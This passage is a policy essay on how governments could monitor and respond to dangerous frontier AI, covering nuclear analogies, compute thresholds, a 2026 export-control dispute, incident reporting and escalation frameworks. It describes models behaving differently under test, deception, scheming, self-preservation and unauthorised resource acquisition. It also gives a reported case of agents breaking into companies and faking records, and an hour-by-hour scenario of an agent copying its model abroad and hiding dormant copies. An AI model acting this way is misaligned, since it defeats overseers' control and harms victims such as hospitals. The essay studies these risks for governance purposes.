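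Running a model is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by between 10 and 1,000 times a year, depending on the level. So a dangerous ability that needs a data centre today may soon need only a few machines, which inspectors would not think to visit.

A developer can also transfer abilities through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. The smaller model takes far less computing to train. Ansari describes how a company could train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a distilled version that falls below the threshold. A rival could also pay for access to a large model and train a smaller one on its answers. Counting chips might reveal the large model but would probably miss the small one.

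Nuclear accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because the plant has less of it afterwards. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find every chip and file where it should be. The largest models fill terabytes, which may make a theft easier to notice while it is happening. Afterwards, the copy can run anywhere with enough chips. Nobody can recall a model that its developer has published, either.

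*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes tying the most capable models to particular machines, so that copies would not run on unregistered chips. That would be the closest thing to an inventory of models. But chips already in use lack the necessary features and will keep working for years, and the proposal could not cover models that people have already downloaded.

Training may also become harder to detect. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on machines spread across continents. In one project the machines exchanged results only every 38 minutes, so their network traffic would not have looked like a single training run. These models were much smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the method can train models that large. If it can, inspectors could no longer rely on finding one very large building.

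### Does an inspector have to be as capable as the inspected?

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the nuclear analogy fails because a technician can weigh plutonium without knowing how to build a bomb, while checking a model's abilities requires an inspector who can keep up with the model and its makers. A test can show that a model has an ability, but it can't prove that the model lacks one. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so more access may not be enough to show what a model can do.

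People who could inspect AI companies are expensive to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years, so it already loses experienced people. An AI agency that copied this rule would lose trained inspectors to the companies it inspected.

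Still, some people outside the developers have the expertise to test frontier models, including staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and METR. Brundage hopes that AI systems will eventually act as auditors. That would help with the workload, but it raises the question of who would check them, as did the use of GPT-5.6 Sol in the Hugging Face investigation.

Nuclear safety regulation is a better model for AI than nuclear safeguards are. Regulators in several countries require reactor operators to show that their reactors are safe enough, and some of the works Hatz reviewed propose the same requirement for AI developers. Checking a developer's safety argument is easier than discovering an AI system's hidden abilities, but the regulator still has to notice what the argument leaves out.

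Writers of AI rules could also make violations easy to recognise. The IAEA has trouble judging intent, and in June 2025 even the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Safeguards agreements avoid this problem because inspectors don't have to show what missing material was for. An AI treaty could likewise make any unreported training run above the threshold a violation, whatever the model did. Inspectors could then establish a breach by counting, but they would still need experts to judge whether a declared run was dangerous.

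### The critics and the replies

*There is no agreement on the danger.* Afina and Lewis wrote in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (June 2023) that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what atomic bombs do. Belfield replied that the main governments already saw frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that testing would provide the missing evidence. The evidence has since grown, and includes AI agents that broke into real companies in 2026, but none of it shows a catastrophe.

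But agreement on the danger may matter less than either side assumes. In 1946 every government knew what the bomb could do, and the Baruch plan still failed. Hatz cites an argument that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The better objection to the nuclear model today is that the United States and China have not found a similar common interest in restraint.

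*AI is intangible.* Afina and Lewis point out that nobody can make a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, while AI is essentially software. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn add in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has no ingredient that a few countries can reliably withhold. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken large numbers of them to China, and Chinese firms may eventually make equally good ones.

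Belfield answers that AI training is very tangible, so inspectors could watch it as they watch uranium enrichment. He also notes that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the goods that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Brundage makes the same point by comparing the single leading chip manufacturer, TSMC, with the nine countries that have nuclear weapons.

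Belfield is right about training and his critics are right about the finished model, and which point matters more depends on the danger. Watching the largest data centres is a sensible way to learn where a new model might escape from the laboratory that built it, but it will do little to stop terrorists from misusing a model they have downloaded.

Belfield rejects the claim that the IAEA failed, saying that most assessments find it remarkably successful. Afina and Lewis, who reject the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI, praise the agency's safeguards even more warmly. They make an exception only for Iraq, which is too generous given the Syrian reactor and Natanz. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* cites an American forecast that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973. Four of them, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, never built one, though inspections were only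 one possible reason. The record does not show that the agency failed, but it offers little reassurance about AI, because inspectors have done worst against governments that hid their work.

*AI is useful for everything.* Horowitz and Kahn's most difficult objection is that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, while a slightly better model makes the country slightly stronger, so no particular amount of AI is worth preventing in the way that one bomb is. The thresholds support this view, since California's for AI is ten times Europe's, while critics of the IAEA's figure for plutonium would only halve it. The objection would be weaker if one developer gained a lasting lead by building a system far beyond human ability, a possibility that Horowitz and Kahn mention but consider unproven.

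They would rather improve existing regulators and standards bodies, such as those for medicines and aviation. Afina and Lewis also prefer the medicines model, along with an international panel to assess the science, which the UN has since created. These are good ways to check products. But the AI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never a product, and an agency for data centres could at least have known that the developer was training it.

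### Twelve years, then forty more

The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and gained the Additional Protocol forty years later. At the same pace, counting from the OpenAI founders' appeal in 2023, an AI agency would open in 2035 and would not be able to search properly for undeclared projects until 2075.

The comparison is a little unfair because much of the forty-year gap passed before Iraq showed that the old rules were inadequate. The reform then took six years, but that is enough time for three to twelve advances in AI if each takes 6 to 24 months. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* illustrates the speed with Anthropic's spending on computing, which was $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

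Ansari estimates that tamper-evident counters and similar tools would be ready for a treaty in six to eight years or more, because chip firms need 18 months to four years to develop them and the new chips then need about four years to spread. The concentration of chip-making, which would let governments require such features, could erode between about 2032 and 2036, so work that began in 2027 might finish just in time.

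Ansari would therefore start with national rules, then bilateral agreements, and finally a multilateral treaty. Ansari says nuclear governance developed in this order, but it mostly didn't, since the IAEA and the NPT both came before the first American–Soviet limits on missiles in 1972. The order still makes sense for AI because national regulators can already use billing records and inspections while engineers work on the counters.

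Some preparation can start before diplomats act. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025) concludes that workable ways to verify AI agreements exist even on pessimistic assumptions, and that research now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker 2023) similarly argues that the right preparations could make AI agreements no harder to verify than nuclear ones have been. The test-ban treaty is an encouraging precedent, since its monitoring design was ready before governments signed it.

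## How can responsibility be assigned before a law exists?

Before a law exists, a government can make an interim assignment, a provisional decision that a named body will do the monitoring until a law or treaty settles the matter. Tamper-evident chips and treaties take years, but a government can decide in an afternoon which of its agencies should watch for escaped AI agents. A single order from Eisenhower gave the Air Force the job of detecting foreign bomb tests. An interim assignment can rest on an executive order, voluntary agreements with developers, or borrowed authority. The United States tried all three in June 2026.

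### An order that could only ask

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls his administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. Unlike McCallum's 2025 speech, the order named a lead. It put a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, in charge of designing a framework for reviewing the most capable models before release, and gave it about two months.

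An executive order can only direct the government's own staff. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have required licences without a statute, and the order cites none. Developers could therefore refuse to take part.

Naming a lead agency is still useful because it can build expertise before it has any power. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the section of Trump's order disclaiming mandatory licensing also directs the government to develop a benchmark for recognising when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which any later licensing law would need. But the Commerce Department stopped asking ten days after Trump signed the order.

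### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its stronger model Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. It had offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

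Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

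Neither power fitted well. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. American law counts the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Fable's users, though, receive only answers, not the model's weights or code, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on the answers, as Anthropic has complained. But the rules don't count giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

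Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, was more sympathetic. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he thought the legal authority plausible on its face, because an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. If so, a ban on all foreign access would depend on the factual question of whether Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block such answers.

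Anthropic and the government disagreed about the facts. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly told the government that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

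Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) answered that the company had received only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, said such information helps defenders far more than attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. The government has not published an evaluation that would settle the matter.

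Hardly anyone could review the decision before it took effect. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve letters like this one. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department.

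Congress could question the order after it was issued. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, including who had tested the model, whether rival models had the same ability, and who in the administration would decide when to restore access. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) reproduces them. Opponents could also challenge the order in court. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge to strike it down, partly on the ground that it exceeded the department's powers.

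Lutnick withdrew the order in stages. On 26 June he let approved organisations use Mythos and let Anthropic's foreign employees return to work on it. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future ones, and report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson, in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, quote Lutnick's warning that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

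The order's defenders can say it worked. Fable came back with additional safeguards, and Kessler told the committee that other companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Borrowed authority can thus give a voluntary agreement some force. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the supposedly voluntary programme was a system of compulsory approval.

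The critics have the stronger case. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and its chief executive had argued for that power days earlier, but both wanted safeguards against arbitrary use. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, so people had reason to suspect a grudge. The government could have eased much of that suspicion by publishing the evidence or applying the same test to rival models.

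### A duty to report sooner

Officials can act in time only if somebody tells them early. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May, but no state law clearly required a report even after the July break-in.

Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of anything likely to change the government's view of the risk. That would include unexpected behaviour, advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security, whether or not anyone has suffered harm. The duty would also cover models a company uses only internally. Under this rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report what its staff saw in May.

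A low threshold will produce many reports, so each has to be easy to write. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice while staff are still handling the problem, and a full account once it is over or when officials ask for one. Companies could combine minor incidents in periodic reports. Officials would need powers to investigate serious cases, since existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

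The reports must also reach someone who can use them. Some states restrict what their agencies may pass on about companies' internal use of AI, so a worrying report might never be shared outside the Illinois office that received it. Arnold and Llerena want states to share them with the federal government, which would in turn share them with Britain and Europe. The EU's AI Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with other countries under an agreement.

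Most of this needs legislation, although less than a licensing system would. Until then, governments could write the same duties into the agreements under which they test models, as Lutnick did when he made Anthropic promise to report malicious activity. Such promises are a weak substitute for legislation. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold said in a statement from LawAI, the legal research group where he works, that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient".

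### Who acts on which warning sign

A report also has to lead to a decision. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) found that developers' safety frameworks took different approaches to escalation and that no clear threshold existed for an emergency response. It recommends agreed criteria for detection. Developers would write escalation plans, rehearse them and prepare ways to contain a model quickly, while governments would track computing resources and consider making reports compulsory. But several recommendations are addressed jointly to developers, government institutes and ministries, so each could wait for the others.

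To identify warning signs, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has borrowed a method from military intelligence. Cold War analysts listed in advance what an enemy would have to do before attacking, such as moving troops, and then watched for it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, do the same for AI. They use "indicator" for a behaviour that could signal a coming loss of control, and "indication" for documented evidence that the behaviour is happening. Their seven indicators include deception, self-preservation and scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing obedient.

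The most practical of the seven is unauthorised resource acquisition, in which a system seeks access, accounts or outside help that nobody gave it. It leaves traces, such as unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions, and data being sent outside the organisation. The paper addresses companies, researchers and policymakers, so someone still has to divide up the monitoring. The developer is best placed to see connections leaving its own machines. A cloud company could notice an unfamiliar customer renting chips and moving a very large file onto them, and a national cyber agency could notice the same pattern across several victims.

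The framework also has a scale from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, at which control has failed and harm is widespread. At level 1, indications appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes cases with evidence of strategic concealment or measurable harm. The July incident is hard to place because it began in a test, as at level 1, but the agents damaged another company and faked records, as at level 4. The scale needs a rule for such cases, presumably that the highest matching level counts. The levels also describe conditions without assigning anyone an action, so a government adopting them would have to specify who must do what at each level.

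In a frontier safety policy, an AI developer states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and which protections it will add if a model has them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Chinese regulators make such policies compulsory. China's emergency law divides disaster management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and the policies would fit into the first two phases. In February 2025, China's national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, so officials could start from an existing system instead of waiting for a separate AI law.

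The advantage of such a policy is that the company decides before it has a finished model to sell. But a company that writes its own thresholds can set them conveniently high, and a test of agents' abilities may miss how they will use them. Zhang and colleagues compare their proposal to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidents, such as automated systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, from cases where an AI system works against its overseers. It proposes handling accidents with circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt a falling stock market or shut down a reactor, which people can reset once they understand the problem. The response to an adversarial system is a series of deliberate steps of rising severity, each of which stays in place until someone has verified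 that the threat is gone.

| Severity | Typical measures | Who would authorise them |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Stop the system, or isolate up to one data centre | The developer, in most cases |
| Class 1 | Shut down groups of data centres or parts of a network | National authorities |
| Class 2 | Shut down power and other critical infrastructure | The highest political level |

Gruetzemacher accepts that a Class 2 response would itself be a catastrophe, cutting off medical care, food and water for perhaps billions of people. Such a response would require very firm evidence, which investigators probably could not get quickly. Class 0 circuit-breakers are much easier to start with, since companies could install them now. The framework leaves out detection and verification, so people would need something like the Institute for Security and Technology's indicators to know when to use it.

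### The risks of acting, and of waiting

Any monitor that covers a lot of activity will raise false alarms. Suppose a developer's software checks 100,000 agent sessions a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. It would raise 36,500 false alarms a year, perhaps for a single real escape. If a second check wrongly passes on only one in a hundred of these, 365 a year reach staff. A third check of the same quality leaves about four. That is tolerable if each one leads to a needless phone call to a government agency, but not if each one shuts down a national network.

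Each check can also miss the real escape. If each of the three catches it 95% of the time, there is about a 14% chance that no report of it reaches the government. A good plan therefore allows minor, reversible steps on weak evidence, such as pausing a test, and requires more evidence for more disruptive steps. Lutnick's letter did the opposite, taking a very disruptive step on contested evidence. Foreign customers had no say in the decision and no warning. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

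The same episode shows how security agencies can take over a subject. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about who may use advanced models as moving out of open politics. The NSA is expert in cyber attacks and can keep secrets, so it is a reasonable choice to test models that are good at hacking. Its work also includes breaking into foreign computers, so it may want some of those abilities. Its expertise in agents that escape by accident is less obvious. Putting a civilian agency in charge, with the NSA as adviser, would reduce the risk of security agencies taking over. The dissenters on the 1947 committee similarly wanted a civilian agency to look for bomb tests.

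Companies can also capture the process. The government reportedly acted against one developer after a warning from another large technology firm, and it vetted the customers who could use new models. OpenAI's Sam Altman objected to the government "picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. A lead agency should record who raised an alarm and what interest they have, and ask someone else to repeat the test.

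Legitimacy depends a good deal on whether companies can know the rules. The administration reportedly finished its review framework in early August but refused to publish it, and it was still secret in October. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that some review before release is reasonable but shows that it doesn't require this much secrecy. For decades, officials published the strength of encryption that needed an export licence but kept their assessment methods classified. A government could likewise publish the abilities that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret.

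De Mooy also fears that a process built on White House discretion will become permanent. This could easily happen, because an interim arrangement reduces the pressure for a law and gives the officials who run it powers that a legislature might not have granted. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. The simplest protection is an expiry date. An interim assignment could lapse after a year unless the government renews it publicly and reports how many alarms it received, how many were false and what it did about them. The letter of 30 June has no expiry date.

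These risks are serious, but governments that waited have still acted without a mandate, and they have done so unprepared. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the events of June on officials who had dismissed the danger and so had done "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", in remarks carried by PYMNTS. Around the same time, Representative Lori Trahan complained that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something goes wrong, as quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. An agency with a published task, a few dozen experts and an expiry date would be easier to hold to account than a government that sends another secret letter.

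### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose an agent escapes from an internal test at a Californian developer, copies its model to a rented server in Frankfurt, and enters the network of a hospital in Leeds. Suppose also that governments have already named lead bodies: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, the AI Office in the European Union, and the AI Security Institute in Britain.

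| Hour | What happens | Who should act | What today's law leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A monitor flags an unapproved connection | The developer's duty officer stops the test unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | Whether the developer must stop the test |
| 1 | Staff find that the agent has copied the model to Frankfurt | The developer sends a short notice to the American and European leads and calls the hosting company | Whether a copy that has hurt nobody is a reportable incident |
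| 2 | The hosting company finds the server | It disconnects the server and preserves the data | Whether it must act on the developer's word |
| 4 | The data show connections to the hospital | The developer warns the hospital and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Whether anyone must warn the hospital |
| 6 | The hospital isolates the affected machines | The cyber centre helps the hospital, and the British lead judges what the agent can do | Which British body is in charge |
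| 12 | A second copy appears on a server in another country, whose owner does not answer | The American lead asks that country's government to shut it down | Who can act if the government refuses |
| 24 | More copies appear | Ministers in the affected countries consider restricting parts of their networks | Who may order this, and on what evidence |
| 72 | Nobody has seen a new copy for a day | The leads check for hidden copies, and the developer starts its full report | Who decides that the incident is over |

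Hour 4 matters most to the patients, but the law does little for them at that point. Under California's narrow definition of an incident, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report until a patient came to harm. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. That report goes to an authority, but the hospital itself needs a phone call within minutes.

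Agreements could fill several of these gaps now. A developer can promise its government partners that it will warn victims directly, and hosting companies can agree to disconnect a server when a developer proves that a stolen model is running on it. Ministers can decide which British body leads, and rehearsals would show whether the phone numbers work.

Agreements can't deal with the silent host at hour 12. Export controls would let Washington stop the developer from offering the model to foreigners, but the developer no longer runs it. The other country's police might be able to seize the server under ordinary criminal law if they believed a foreign agency's account of what was on it. If they didn't, the remaining options would be diplomacy, cutting off traffic to the server, or breaking into it, which might be a crime there.

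It is also hard to judge when the incident is over. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system could hide dormant copies on ordinary devices and restart when people relax, so a quiet day is weak evidence that it has ended. Toronto celebrated the end of SARS too soon. The hospital will want its machines back long before anyone can be sure they are safe, and at present it would have to rely on the word of the company whose agent broke in.
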